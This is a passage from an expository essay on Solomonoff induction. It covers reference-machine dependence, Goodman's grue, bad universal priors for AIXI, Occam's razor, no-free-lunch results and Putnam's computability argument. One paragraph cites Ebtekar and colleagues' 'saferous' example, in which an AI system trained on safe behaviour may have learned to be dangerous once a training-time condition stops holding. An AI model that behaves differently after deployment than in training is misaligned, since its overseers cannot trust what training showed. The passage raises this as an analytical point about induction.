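In the light example, the true model eventually takes the lead and keeps it. Poland and Hutter also construct cases in which the lead keeps changing. In the simplest, two models, U and V, both assign higher and higher probability to the next symbol being a 1, and they take turns assigning the higher probability. The table shows what happens when every symbol is a 1. The ratio is the probability V has assigned to the data so far, divided by the probability U has assigned to the same data.

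| Step | U's probability of a 0 | V's probability of a 0 | Ratio after this step | Leader after this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0.667 | U |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0.778 | V |
| 3 | 1/16 | 1/8 | 0.726 | U |
| 4 | 1/16 | 1/32 | 0.750 | V |
| 5 | 1/64 | 1/32 | 0.738 | U |
| 6 | 1/64 | 1/128 | 0.744 | V |

The ratio converges to about 0.742 but falls below that value after every odd step and rises above it after every even step. If V's prior is larger than U's by exactly the factor that cancels this limit, about 1.35, the lead changes at every step forever. This happens when every symbol is a 1, which has a 47% chance if U is the true source. The example needs a finely tuned prior and models that come ever closer to certainty. Poland and Hutter prove that the lead settles with probability one if every model treats the symbols as independent and keeps all its non-zero probabilities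 above some fixed minimum. The lead can also keep changing when a model's forecasts depend on earlier symbols. In a more elaborate construction of this kind, the true source is a fair coin and there is a probability of at least 3/4 that the lead never settles.

These changes do little harm, because U and V soon make almost the same forecasts. More generally, Hutter proved in 2009 that if the list of models includes the true source, the leader's forecasts converge to the source's with probability one, even for events that depend on the entire future and even if the lead never settles. The leader is therefore consistent, like the mixture, but it may take exponentially longer than the mixture to become accurate. For simpler lists, such as coins with fixed biases, the lead does settle on the true model.

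### What a posterior weight says about reliability

A model's posterior weight is a better guide to its next forecast than its rank is. The mixture's forecast is the average of its members' forecasts, weighted by their posteriors, so the probability that a model with posterior weight *v* gives the next symbol differs from the mixture's by at most 1 − *v*. A leader with 99.9% of the weight is within 0.1 percentage points of the mixture. In the example of the light, the first leader had only about 0.1% of the weight, and almost all the other models made a different forecast.

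Even a top-ranked model with 99.9% of the weight has infinite log loss if it assigns probability zero to an event that then occurs. If the mixture gave that event a small positive probability, its own loss is finite. Over all future data, the mixture's total log loss exceeds that model's by at most log<sub>2</sub>(1/*v*), where *v* is the model's current weight. For *v* = 0.999, this is about 0.0014 bits.

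How strongly a model's high weight supports the claim that it is the true source depends on whether the weight came from the data or from the model's short program. A step in Poland and Hutter's 2005 proofs shows that a given false model has at most a 1/*c* chance of ever assigning the data *c* times as much probability as the true source does. For example, its chance of ever getting ten bits ahead of the true source in log loss is at most 1 in 1,024. With many false models, the chance that at least one of them does so can be higher. This limit doesn't apply to a lead that comes from a shorter program, because that lead existed before there were any data.

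A false model can even keep the highest weight forever. In another example from Poland and Hutter, the true source always prints 0 and has a prior of 1/8. The only other model assigns a probability of 2<sup>−*t*</sup> to a 1 at step *t*. If that model has the remaining 7/8 of the prior, its posterior never falls below 66%. But its forecasts are excellent after a few steps, and by step 20 it assigns a probability of about one in a million to a 1.

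A model that predicts badly can also get a high weight if the list contains nothing better. Suppose a forecaster considers only two coins, which give a 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.9, and starts with equal priors. The light then alternates for 20 steps. The first coin now has a posterior of more than 99.99%, yet it loses more than one bit per symbol on a pattern that a very short program predicts perfectly. Poland and Hutter warn in their 2006 paper that both the mixture and the highest-ranked model can fail very badly when the true source is missing from the list. Solomonoff's list includes every computable source, so only an uncomputable one could be missing. Anyone who uses a shorter list needs some other reason to think that it contains the source or a good approximation to it.

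## How much does the ranking depend on the choice of reference machine?

Every reference machine gives weight to the same models, but the weights depend on program lengths, which vary from machine to machine. The invariance theorem limits how much these lengths can vary. This limit often makes the choice of machine unimportant for long data records, but it still allows almost any ranking for short ones.

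### The invariance theorem

Let *U* and *V* be two universal machines. Since *U* can imitate *V*, there is a fixed string *t* that makes *U* treat whatever follows it as a program for *V*. This string is a translator, much like an interpreter for one programming language written in another. If *K<sub>U</sub>* and *K<sub>V</sub>* are the Kolmogorov complexities on the two machines, then for every string *x*

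*K<sub>U</sub>*(*x*) ≤ *K<sub>V</sub>*(*x*) + length(*t*).

To prove this, let *p* be the shortest program that prints *x* on *V*. Then *t* followed by *p* is a program of *K<sub>V</sub>*(*x*) + length(*t*) bits that prints *x* on *U*, so the shortest program for *x* on *U* can't be longer than that. *V* can also simulate *U*, so swapping the machines gives a bound in the other direction. The two complexities therefore never differ by more than the length of the longer translator, however long *x* is. *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* (2026) explains that this is why authors usually leave out the machine and write about "the" Kolmogorov complexity of a string.

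The regret bound gives the same limit for forecasts. The mixture on *V* is one of the models in the mixture on *U*, with *t* as its code, so the total log loss of the mixture on *U* is at most length(*t*) bits higher than that of the mixture on *V*. With a translator of 10,000 bits and a record of 100 million symbols, the excess averages at most 0.0001 bits per symbol.

The ranking of two models depends on the gap between their program lengths. Changing the reference machine can lengthen one model's program by at most the length of a translator from the old machine to the new one, and shorten the other's by at most the length of a translator in the opposite direction. The gap therefore changes by at most the sum of the translators' lengths. Once the data separate two models by more than this sum, changing the machine can't reverse their order.

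Translators may be long. Kolmogorov hoped they would take only hundreds of bits. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen, 2025) quotes Levin's reply that complexity often appears in an exponent, where only a difference of tens of bits is acceptable. Levin proposed a machine that he thought might achieve this, but apparently nobody used it. John Tromp later built a universal program of only 425 bits in combinatory logic, a very compact formal language. For ordinary programming languages, Bauwens and colleagues roughly guess 10,000 to 100,000 bits, based on the few kilobytes that a Pascal compiler took up on early home computers. Even 425 bits can change the odds between two models by a factor of about 10<sup>128</sup>.

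### One record, two rankings

Suppose a second reference machine has a short command for model C, which alternates for 16 symbols and then prints only ones. C takes 4 bits on this machine, and A, which alternates forever, takes 14. B, the fair coin, still takes 5. The table shows the ranking scores after the light has alternated for 16 steps.

| | Log loss | Length on first machine | Score on first machine | Length on second machine | Score on second machine |
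|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| B | 16 | 5 | 21 | 5 | 21 |
| C | 0 | 22 | 22 | 4 | 4 |

Given the same evidence, A outweighs C by 4,096 (2<sup>12</sup>) to 1 on the first machine, and C outweighs A by 1,024 (2<sup>10</sup>) to 1 on the second. If these are the only models, the probability that the next symbol is 0 falls from 99.95% to about 0.1%. The gap between A and C has moved by 22 bits, which is less than three characters of ordinary text, so the two translators must have a combined length of at least 22 bits.

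If the next symbol is 0 after all, the forecaster using the second machine loses about ten bits, C is ruled out, and A leads B by 256 to 1. Even if the light alternates forever, that forecaster's total log loss is at most 14 bits, compared with at most 10 on the first machine. The choice of machine therefore has little effect on total loss in the long run, although it determines the forecast at step 17.

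Sterkenburg points out that the effect of the choice of machine depends on whether we fix the machines or the data first. If we fix two machines and let the data grow, the complexity per symbol on one machine converges to that on the other. If we fix the data and then choose the machines, the ratio between the probabilities that their mixtures assign to the data "can be literally anything".

Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives an example of how easily the choice of machine can change a string's probability. If we toss a coin a million times and call the resulting string *s*, a natural machine almost certainly has no short program for *s* and gives it a probability of about 2<sup>−1,000,000</sup>. We can then build a machine that prints *s* if its first input bit is 0, and otherwise passes the rest of its input to the natural machine. The new machine is also universal, because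 it can run any of the natural machine's programs with a single 1 bit added in front, and it gives *s* a probability above 1/2.

### Grue

The objection that the second machine is rigged, because C is a complicated rule with a short name, is harder to defend than it looks. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed why in the 1950s with an invented property, "grue." A thing is grue if someone examines it before some chosen future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well, but they disagree about emeralds that people first examine after the date.

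How complicated a colour word looks depends on which words a language treats as basic. "Grue" seems artificial to us because its definition mentions a date. People who grew up with "grue" and its opposite, "bleen" (green and blue swapped), as their basic colour words would need the same date to define "green", which would mean grue for things examined before the date and bleen for all others.

We can do the same with the light. Up to step 16, the light is "onn" when it is on. After step 16, it is "onn" when it is on at an even step or off at an odd step. If C is right, the light alternates between not-onn and onn forever. If A is right, it alternates for 16 steps and is onn at every step after that. A language that has "onn" instead of "on" as its basic word therefore gives C the simple program and A the complicated one.

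Ebtekar and colleagues describe a version of the riddle for AI safety. Suppose developers train a system on safe responses, and some condition holds throughout training but not once people start using the system. Define "saferous" as safe while the condition holds and dangerous otherwise. Every training example is both safe and saferous, so the examples don't determine which of the two the system has learned.

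A universal prior does not solve Goodman's riddle, because choosing a reference machine raises the same problem as choosing a language. But it limits how often a strange language can mislead. At most 2<sup>14</sup>, or 16,384, models can have codes of 14 bits or fewer, so the second machine can rank only finitely many switching models above A. If the light keeps alternating past the last of their switching times, A outranks every switching model that still fits. The same happens on every reference machine, but the number of steps it takes depends on the machine, and no upper limit holds for all machines.

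### Bad universal priors

Universality is a weak requirement. If *M* is any universal mixture and *Q* is any computable predictor, the mixture 0.999 × *Q* + 0.001 × *M* is also universal, because it still gives positive weight to every model. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves this as a lemma in a more general setting. Yet the new mixture's first forecasts are almost exactly those of *Q*, even if *Q* predicts badly. The harm to prediction is limited, because the new mixture's total log loss is at most about ten bits higher than that of *M* on any sequence.

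Leike and Hutter show that a bad prior can do far more harm to an agent that chooses its own actions than to one that only predicts. They study AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which extends Solomonoff induction. AIXI weights all computable environments by a universal prior and takes the actions with the highest expected reward.

"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" (Leike and Hutter, 2015) constructs a "dogmatic prior" around any computable policy, or rule for how to act. The prior puts most of its weight on an environment that behaves like an ordinary universal mixture while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. All other environments keep a little weight, so the prior is still universal. While the agent follows the policy, this environment and the ordinary mixture predict the same observations, so no evidence can lower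 the environment's weight. If that weight is 99% and total reward is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the agent expects at most 0.01 from departing. It therefore keeps following the policy as long as it expects more than that from doing so.

The policy may be very bad. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and the policy gets every third bit right. Its average reward is 1/3. Random guessing would average 1/2, but the agent never tries it.

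In another example, the "indifference prior", the agent cares only about its first *m* steps. The reference machine uses the first *m* bits of each program to scramble the agent's actions before they reach the environment. Since those bits are random, the agent expects every policy to do equally well.

A sequence predictor sees the next symbol whether its forecast was good or bad, so it gets evidence against bad prior weights. AIXI may never take the action that would produce such evidence. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI's optimality is relative to the reference machine. Extra exploration can help, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* recommends Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks an environment at random from its posterior and acts for a while as if it were real. But exploration can also be dangerous, and it can't distinguish between models that agree on everything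 the agent could ever observe.

### The search for a natural machine

These examples use machines that most people would call unnatural. An obvious remedy is to allow only natural machines, which could be defined as those with short translators to and from some trusted machine. Leike and Hutter object that this only moves the problem to the choice of the trusted machine. The requirement may also fail to exclude some dogmatic priors. The machine for the 99% threat needs only seven extra bits to run the trusted machine. The translator in the other direction mainly has to describe the trusted machine and the policy, which is very short if the policy is "do nothing".

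A stricter definition of universality doesn't reduce the dependence on the reference machine. Kolmogorov required only that a machine's complexities never exceed another machine's by more than a constant, whereas Solomonoff required a translator that works for every program. Bauwens and colleagues prove that for the basic form of Kolmogorov complexity, both requirements allow exactly the same complexity functions, including some that take only even values and others that take only odd ones.

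Müller tried to identify natural reference machines by comparing how many bits each machine needs to imitate the others. In his example, a rigged machine needs only one bit to imitate a natural one, but the natural machine needs about a million bits to imitate the rigged one. Perhaps unnatural machines are generally hard to imitate.

To test this, he defined a random walk among universal machines. At each step, the current machine reads one random bit. It then responds to the rest of its input as some machine, often a different one, would respond from the start, and the walk moves to that machine. The walk continues indefinitely, avoiding any bit that leads to a machine that is not universal. If the walk spent a fixed share of its time at each machine, regardless of where it started, those shares would be natural weights. Averaging over the machines with these weights would give every string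 a probability that no longer depended on a single machine.

No such shares exist, because the walk may never return to the ordinary machines. Müller constructs an infinite chain of universal machines, which he compares to a computer virus. The first reads one bit, the second two, the third three, and so on. If all the bits a machine reads are 0, the walk returns to an ordinary machine. Otherwise it moves to the next machine in the chain. The chance that it never leaves the chain is 1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × …, or about 29%.

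A second proof shows that the problem goes deeper than this chain. Suppose we rename all outputs by some computable rule, such as swapping 0s and 1s. The complete set of universal machines stays the same, so natural weights would have to give a string and its new name equal probability. But suitable renamings can turn any string into infinitely many others. All of them would need the same probability, which would have to be zero. (The principle of indifference fails on an infinite list for the same reason.)

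Some smaller sets of machines do have fixed shares. But renaming the outputs of such a set produces another set that works equally well, so we would still have to choose between the two sets. Müller gives the example of a box of gas, whose state we can write down with the positions first or the velocities first. He concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail. His argument is convincing against any method that treats all computable renamings alike, but it does not rule out preferring one encoding for a reason that comes from the forecaster's own situation.

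### Measuring length from an information vantage point

Ebtekar and colleagues give such a reason. They measure program length from the forecaster's "information vantage point", a machine with access to everything the forecaster already knows, instead of looking for a machine that is natural for everyone.

The machine has two input tapes. One holds the program, and the other, the oracle tape, holds a string *q* that contains all the forecaster's information, such as files, software and past records. Programs can look up anything in *q*. *M<sup>q</sup>* is this machine's Solomonoff mixture when *q* is on the oracle tape.

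A program's length now excludes any information the program can look up. To produce the text of *Hamlet*, a program may have to contain the whole play. With a decompression tool it needs only a compressed copy, and with an internet connection it needs only a download command. Similarly, if *q* contains an interpreter for a programming language, a translator for that language needs little more than the interpreter's address.

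If *q* is finite, this is ordinary Solomonoff induction on a reference machine with *q* built in. Müller's rigged machine is therefore a sensible choice for someone who has a record of the million coin tosses, and the machine that favours C suits someone whose maintenance schedule shows the light staying on after step 16.

Ebtekar and colleagues choose this machine because forecasters can only use methods that are accessible to them, an idea they take from the philosopher Gerhard Schurz. No predictor is best on all possible data, but we need not worry about losing to a program that happens to contain next year's share prices, because we have no way to find it. We only need to do nearly as well as the methods we could have used, which they argue are the ones with short programs from our vantage point. People do write long programs, but they do it by reasoning, searching or copying, and a short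 program could do the same with the same information and unlimited time.

They apply this to a small puzzle like Goodman's. An unknown function on the numbers 0 to 18 returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. If we keep only the remainder after dividing by 19, both *x* and *x*<sup>3</sup> − 4*x*<sup>2</sup> − 6*x* + 9 fit, but for an input of 0 the first gives 0 and the second gives 9. A forecaster can easily write a program that settles on the first rule after one observation, but nobody has an accessible way to single out the second before seeing all three observations, because its coefficients were derived from them.

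Their theorem on regret, mentioned earlier, makes the idea precise. Let *p* be a rival predictor's code, and let *M<sup>p,q</sup>* be the mixture with both *p* and *q* on the oracle tape. Define the information that *p* adds about *x* as

*I*(*p* : *x*) = log loss of *M<sup>q</sup>* − log loss of *M<sup>p,q</sup>*,

which is the number of bits that the mixture would save on *x* if it had access to the rival's code. Then, on any data *x*,

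log loss of *M<sup>q</sup>* − log loss of the rival ≤ *I*(*p* : *x*) + *c*,

where *c* depends only on the underlying two-tape machine.

With *p* on the oracle tape, a short fixed program can run the rival, so *M<sup>p,q</sup>* loses at most *c* bits more than the rival. The regret of *M<sup>q</sup>* against *M<sup>p,q</sup>* is *I*(*p* : *x*) by definition, so its regret against the rival is at most *I*(*p* : *x*) + *c* bits.

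The theorem's result depends largely on the definition, and on its own the theorem would not show that good rivals are hard to find. A second theorem fills this gap. If a procedure of *r* bits writes the rival's code, even if it makes random choices, the code contains on average at most *r* bits of new information about the data, plus a constant. A 50-bit procedure can write a program of a billion bits, but we can't expect that program to beat *M<sup>q</sup>* by much more than 50 bits.

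Ebtekar and colleagues point out some of the guarantee's limits. It applies only to log loss, not to the number of wrong guesses. On one sequence, a forecaster who follows *M<sup>q</sup>* guesses every symbol wrong, while either "always 0" or "always 1" is right at least half the time. They consider this sequence unnatural because no computable process would generate it.

The forecast also depends on whether past observations count as data or as background knowledge. If the forecaster treats a run of 0s as data, the probability that the next bit is 1 shrinks towards zero as the run grows. If the run is only background knowledge on the oracle tape, that probability never falls below some fixed positive level, because no model has had to predict the run.

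The constant *c* is the most serious reason to doubt the ranking. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that people could agree on a minimal two-tape machine, perhaps one based on physics, to keep the constants small. But a shift of just over 12 bits would put C above A, and the addresses of items in *q* can easily differ by that much between machines. The theorem bounds the total loss of *M<sup>q</sup>* but doesn't determine which of two models with equal log loss ranks higher.

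### What two observers can still agree on

Suppose Ana has only the light's record, while Ben also has the maintenance schedule. Ana ranks A first and Ben ranks C first only because they disagree about program lengths, and neither has made a mistake. They agree on the log loss of every model so far, and after step 17 they will agree on which of A and C has been ruled out.

The theorem also limits how much worse either person's predictions can be than the other's. Ben's mixture is one of the predictors the theorem compares with Ana's, so her total log loss exceeds his by at most the information that his files add about the light, plus a constant. The same holds with the names swapped. Ana loses about 11 bits at step 17 if the schedule is right, and Ben loses about ten if it is out of date. If they pool their files, the resulting mixture will do at most a constant number of bits worse than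 either of their own on any data.

Strangers who can't pool what they know might look for a shared standard. Bauwens and colleagues suggest that a large language model could be that standard, since its training data contain so much of what people know. The strangers would still have to agree on which model to use.

If the light's source is computable, Ana's and Ben's forecasts both converge to its probabilities, and so to each other, with probability one. Sterkenburg adds that for any two Solomonoff mixtures, there are exceptional sequences on which their forecasts never converge to each other. Sven Neth has argued that even the usual convergence can fail if forecasters use computable approximations of the mixtures.

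*Realism about the external world* (2026) uses a stricter test that accepts only predictions that hold for every universal machine. If the light alternates forever, A will eventually rank above B on every machine, so that prediction passes. The prediction that A ranks above C after 16 symbols fails because it depends on the choice of machine.

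## Does the theory justify preferring simple models?

After seeing 16 alternations, most people would rank A, which alternates forever, above C, which then switches to ones, because A is simpler. They are following Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Simple models are easier to use and check, so the razor is easy to defend as a practical rule. The claim that simpler models are also more likely to lead to the truth is controversial, and Solomonoff's theory seems to prove it.

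### From short programs to the truth

Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, reconstructs the argument from a standard textbook by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi, who call compression "almost always the best strategy" for predictors of Solomonoff's kind. It has two premises:

1. Solomonoff mixtures favour simplicity. They tend to give more probability to whichever next symbol makes the whole record easier to compress.
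2. Solomonoff mixtures are reliable. If the source is computable, their forecasts converge to its probabilities with probability one.

The conclusion is that predictors with a preference for simplicity are reliable in essentially every case.

The light illustrates the first premise. After 16 alternations, the mixture gives a probability of 99.95% to another 0, the symbol that keeps the record easy to compress. The second premise is the consistency result from Solomonoff's 1978 theorem. If a preference for simplicity and success at prediction were separate properties, a proof connecting them would be a strong reason to trust Occam's razor.

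### Where the reliability comes from

Sterkenburg argues that the proof doesn't justify preferring simple models. It relies on dominance, which requires every model to have positive weight but doesn't require shorter programs to have more of it.

Suppose we swap the starting weights of A and C, so that A gets 2<sup>−22</sup> and C gets 2<sup>−10</sup>, and keep the other weights the same. The new mixture favors C, the more complicated model. Counting only A, B and C, it predicts a 1 at step 17 and loses about 11 bits if a 0 appears. But it still dominates every model, so it remains reliable. The guarantee weakens only in that, if A is the true source, the limit on the mixture's expected total squared error rises from about 6.9 to about 15.2.

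The first premise depends on how the priors are written. Wood and colleagues' proof lets us define the same class of priors by model weights alone, without referring to program length. Using a Solomonoff mixture then amounts to Bayesian forecasting on the assumption that the source is computable, at least in the broad sense that an algorithm can approximate its probabilities from below. Sterkenburg restates the argument as the claim that predictors based on this assumption are reliable if the source is computable. That is true, but not because of anything special about computability or simplicity. A forecaster who considers only coins with biases of 0.1, 0.2 and so on is equally reliable if the source is one of those coins.

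Sterkenburg also uses the fact that the coin supplying the machine's input need not be fair. If the coin is biased, a shorter input does not always get more weight. For example, with a coin that gives a 1 nine times in ten, an input of twenty 1s has a probability of about 12%, while an input of four 0s has a probability of 0.01%.

Any prior can be described as a preference for simplicity if we give each model a code whose length is minus the base-2 logarithm of its prior, rounded up. Under prior B from the first example of the light, Alternate gets a code of 1 bit, Coin 4 bits and Switch 7 bits. A forecaster who had put 90% on Switch and 1% on Alternate would give Switch 1 bit and Alternate 7 bits, and could call Switch the simplest model. Ebtekar and colleagues, who defend universal induction, accept this point and describe simplicity as apparently "a catch-all term for any possible preference".

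No prior can keep giving more weight to more complex models indefinitely, because only finitely many models can exceed any given positive weight. This is only weak support for preferring simple models, because it holds on every reference machine and allows any ranking of the first 2<sup>1000</sup> models.

A preference for short programs speeds up learning when the source has a short program. The limit on the total squared error is about 6.9 for a source with a 10-bit program and 693 for one with a 1,000-bit program. The preference therefore helps in a world whose sources have short programs on the chosen machine, but Occam's razor was supposed to settle whether our world is like that.

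### Nineteen values and three observations

The no-free-lunch theorems imply that a forecaster cannot rely on data alone, without preferring some models to others. A puzzle from Ebtekar and colleagues shows why by simple counting. Suppose we know that a function maps the whole numbers from 0 to 18 to numbers in the same range and leaves 4, 8 and 11 unchanged, and we want its value for 0.

We haven't seen 16 of the inputs, and each could have any of 19 outputs, so 19<sup>16</sup> functions fit the observations, or about 288 quintillion. If the answer for 0 is 7, the other 15 unseen inputs can still vary, so 19<sup>15</sup> of those functions give that answer, or about 15 quintillion. The count is the same for every other answer. In general, if a function has *n* possible inputs and *k* possible outputs, then *m* observations fit *k*<sup>*n*−*m*</sup> functions, and *k*<sup>*n*−*m*−1</sup>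 of them give each possible answer for an unseen input.

A Bayesian who gives every function the same prior therefore still gives each answer a 1 in 19 chance. Testing guesses on fresh data doesn't help either. If we pick functions at random from those that fit, and keep the first one that also gets five new points right, we need about 2.5 million tries on average, and that function still has only a 1 in 19 chance of being right at each remaining point.

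The rule *f*<sub>1</sub>(*x*) = *x* and the puzzle's cubic rule, *f*<sub>2</sub>, both fit the data, but *f*<sub>1</sub> gives the answer 0, which most people prefer, and *f*<sub>2</sub> gives 9. A natural objection to *f*<sub>2</sub> is that there are 130,321 cubic rules, enough to fit any three points. There are only 361 straight-line rules, and three random values fit one of them only once in 19 times, so the fit of *f*<sub>1</sub> seems to mean more. However, *f*<sub>2</sub> also belongs to a family of 361, the rules that begin with *x*<sup>3</sup> − 4*x*<sup>2</sup> and end with any straight line. Ebtekar and colleagues admit that they built this family around the data, but ask why it feels tailored when the straight lines don't. Whichever of the two rules is true, the family containing it does well and the other does badly.

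Low polynomial degree isn't a general guide either. The rule that returns 0 for inputs below 10 and 10 for all others is very easy to program, but straight lines fit it poorly.

Statistical learning theory, the mathematics of how well a fit to examples carries over to new cases, supports a more modest version of Occam's razor. If we choose a small family of rules before seeing the data, a rule from it that fits well will probably keep fitting. In 2025, Sterkenburg used this theory to argue for the razor. According to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), this argument does not assume that the true hypothesis is simple. The theory gives us a reason to choose a small family, but both families in the puzzle have 361 members, and we can't tell from the theory which one contains a good rule.

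### Why past success doesn't settle it

The same counting gives no reason to prefer a straight line to a strange cubic even if straight lines have served us better in past problems. Suppose someone has solved 1,000 puzzles of this kind, learned the complete function each time, and found a straight line in every case. There are 19<sup>19</sup> possible functions, or about 2 × 10<sup>24</sup>. If we number them, the series of puzzles is itself a function from each puzzle's number to the number of its solution. Among all the ways the series could continue, each of the 19<sup>19</sup> functions is the solution to puzzle 1,001 equally often.

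The same problem applies to evolution. In a toy model from Ebtekar and colleagues, every creature in an infinite population carries one of these functions in its genes and survives a day only if the function gives the right output for that day's input. The right output is always the input itself. The creatures that survive tests on 4, 8 and 11 all have functions that are right for those three inputs. If every function was equally common in the first generation, only 1 in 19 of these survivors will survive a new input on the fourth day, which is no better than chance. Real organisms didn't start with every function equally common. Molecules form some simple computing machines far more readily than others, so functions with simple circuits were more common from the beginning. This bias may explain how learning started, but it doesn't show that the same bias will keep working.

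*No Free Lunch Theorem, Inductive Skepticism, and the Optimality of Meta-Induction* (Schurz, 2016) describes the no-free-lunch theorem as a radical version of David Hume's eighteenth-century doubt about induction. Hume argued that the past success of induction can't justify relying on it, because the step from past to future is itself an induction. Someone who always bet against past patterns could defend that policy in a similarly circular way, by arguing that it has failed so far and so, by its own logic, should succeed from now on.

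Rathmanner and Hutter acknowledge that the appeal to past success is circular. They argue that any agent has to exploit structure to learn, that the world is plainly full of structure, and that Solomonoff induction assumes only that some structure exists, without specifying which kind. Micah Goldblum and colleagues argued in 2024 that real datasets and machine learning models share a low complexity, which would explain why one model can succeed in so many fields. Ebtekar and colleagues don't dispute this, but they ask what the complexity is relative to and point out that any argument from what has worked leads back to puzzle 1,001. I think they are right about the logic, though the observation is still good evidence for anyone who already accepts induction.

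### Does the world have to be computable?

Solomonoff induction assumes that the data come from a computable source. This assumption is weaker than it sounds, because only the source's probabilities must be computable, not the individual symbols. A fair coin is a computable source, although with probability one no program could print its infinite sequence of results. The mixture also predicts well for some uncomputable sources. If a coin's bias is an uncomputable number, a short program can still estimate it from the tosses so far. One such program uses Laplace's rule, which over a million tosses loses at most about 20 bits more than a predictor that knows the bias. The mixture's extra loss is at most that plus the length of the program.

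The assumption could still be false. The statistician Mark Schervish remarked that nature, as far as he knew, is not "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians are". Sterkenburg sees little reason to turn a limit on what we can calculate into a law about the world.

*Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, by the computer engineer Wei Dai, gives an example of a hypothesis that the prior rules out. In a simple version, aliens offer us a box that they say can determine whether any given program will ever stop. Turing proved that no program can do this in every case, so no model in the mixture describes a box that is always right, and that hypothesis has a prior of zero. Most people would give the aliens' claim a small positive probability.

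Dai's own version is harder to escape. Basing the prior on descriptions in a richer logical language, instead of on programs, could include the original box but would still exclude another. Alfred Tarski proved that no sufficiently strong language of this kind can define truth for its own sentences, so a box that decides whether any given sentence of the new language is true has no description in that language and gets a prior of zero.

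The usual reply is that the regret bound holds for any source. Suppose Ben believes in the aliens' box and uses its past answers to predict which conjectures mathematicians will prove. If a 5,000-bit program could carry out his method, the mixture's total log loss is at most 5,000 bits higher than his, because the mixture includes that program. Ben can't calculate the box's future answers any more than a program can, so his belief, though true, gives him no advantage beyond those 5,000 bits.

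The mixture even predicts the box itself well. Suppose the box reports whether each program in a fixed list of a million stops. To reproduce all its answers, we only need to know how many of those programs stop. We can run them side by side until that many have stopped, and the others never will. The count takes 20 bits, so the mixture loses at most 20 bits on the million answers, plus the length of these instructions.

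Dai asks whether this is good enough, given that the mixture never arrives at what we would consider a correct belief. I think it is mostly good enough for forecasting. It isn't good enough for finding the truth, because every computable imitation of the box eventually gives a wrong answer or no answer, and the ranking can only replace it with another imitation. The reply also assumes that human reasoning is computable, which is harder to be sure of in a world where someone can build such a box.

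### The best available method

If the limit of computability applies to forecasters instead of to the world, the theory can show that a method is optimal, but not that it is reliable. An optimal method does about as well as any rival, even if all of them do badly, whereas a reliable one finds the right probabilities. Sterkenburg compares this with Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction in the 1930s. Reichenbach accepted that induction might fail but hoped to show that it succeeds if any method does.

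One objection to Reichenbach was that a clairvoyant might predict better than any scientist. Schurz answers it with meta-induction, which applies induction to the track records of competing methods and combines their forecasts, weighted by those records. If the clairvoyant has the best record, the meta-inductivist gives her forecasts the most weight. The candidates are all the methods accessible to the forecaster. *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations* explains that access to a method's predictions is enough, so the forecaster doesn't need to understand how the clairvoyant makes hers.

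Suppose an engineer, a clairvoyant and a gambler each forecast the light, and each starts with a third of the weight. By the regret bound, a Bayesian mixture of the three loses at most log<sub>2</sub> 3, or about 1.6 bits, more than the best of them, whatever the light does. Schurz proves results of this kind for his own weighting method. He then adds that ordinary induction has so far had a better record than its rivals, so meta-induction gives us reason to use it. This second step relies on past success, but Schurz argues that it isn't circular, because the case for meta-induction doesn't rely on past success.

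This is compatible with the no-free-lunch theorems, which say that all methods have the same average success, because a method can do slightly worse than a rival in a great many possible worlds and far better in a few. The physicist David Wolpert, who proved some of the best-known no-free-lunch theorems, objected that Schurz's account favours a prior on which all frequencies are equally likely, like the first forecaster's in the urn example. Schurz replies in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem* (2023) that meta-induction isn't tied to any particular prior.

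A more serious difficulty is that people keep inventing new methods. Sterkenburg, in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, argues that Schurz needs a form of optimality that holds even as new methods are added. A Solomonoff mixture avoids the problem by including every computable method from the start, but the resulting mixture isn't computable, so it isn't a method available to us.

Schurz's argument doesn't favour simple methods. We can give three forecasters equal starting weights, but we can't do that with infinitely many, so we need a way to decide which ones get more. Ebtekar and colleagues supply one with their vantage-point argument, which favours the methods that are easiest to reach.

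### What each side would have to show

A defender of Occam's razor would need a measure of simplicity that doesn't already depend on a choice of prior, and would then have to show that real sources tend to be simple by that measure, without relying on the past success of simple theories. Sterkenburg allows that someone might argue for computability as a privileged kind of simplicity. But he adds that the predictor would still be reliable because its list of models includes the true source, as with any other countable list.

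Defenders of the argument from optimality have less to prove. They would have to show that the methods available to us are those with short programs, that the constants in the bounds are small compared with the records we have, and that some of the benefit remains for a forecaster who can't compute the mixture.

A sceptic who relies on the no-free-lunch theorems has to defend giving every function the same weight. That equal weighting is also a prior, and nobody who held it could learn anything. Sterkenburg's advice to study each method's own assumptions doesn't depend on that prior. But to make his advice a full alternative, he would have to show that studying assumptions one method at a time can explain why a few very general methods succeed on so many unrelated problems.

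## Can the ranking be computed, or approximated with any guarantee?

No algorithm can compute the Solomonoff mixture, so practical applications need a computable substitute. Putnam's 1963 argument against Carnap's inductive logic shows that there is a limit to how good any such substitute can be.

### Putnam's argument

Putnam required a universal method of prediction to eventually detect every pattern that a computer can generate, and to be one that a computer can carry out. He proved that no method meets both conditions. His proof was fairly involved, but Sterkenburg gives a version that takes only a few lines.

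Every computable predictor does badly on some computable binary sequence. A program can build this sequence one symbol at a time by running the predictor and adding whichever symbol has the lower predicted probability, or a 0 if the probabilities are equal. The predictor gives each symbol that appears a probability of at most 1/2, so it loses at least one bit per step. The program that builds the sequence predicts it perfectly, so the predictor's regret against that program grows without limit.

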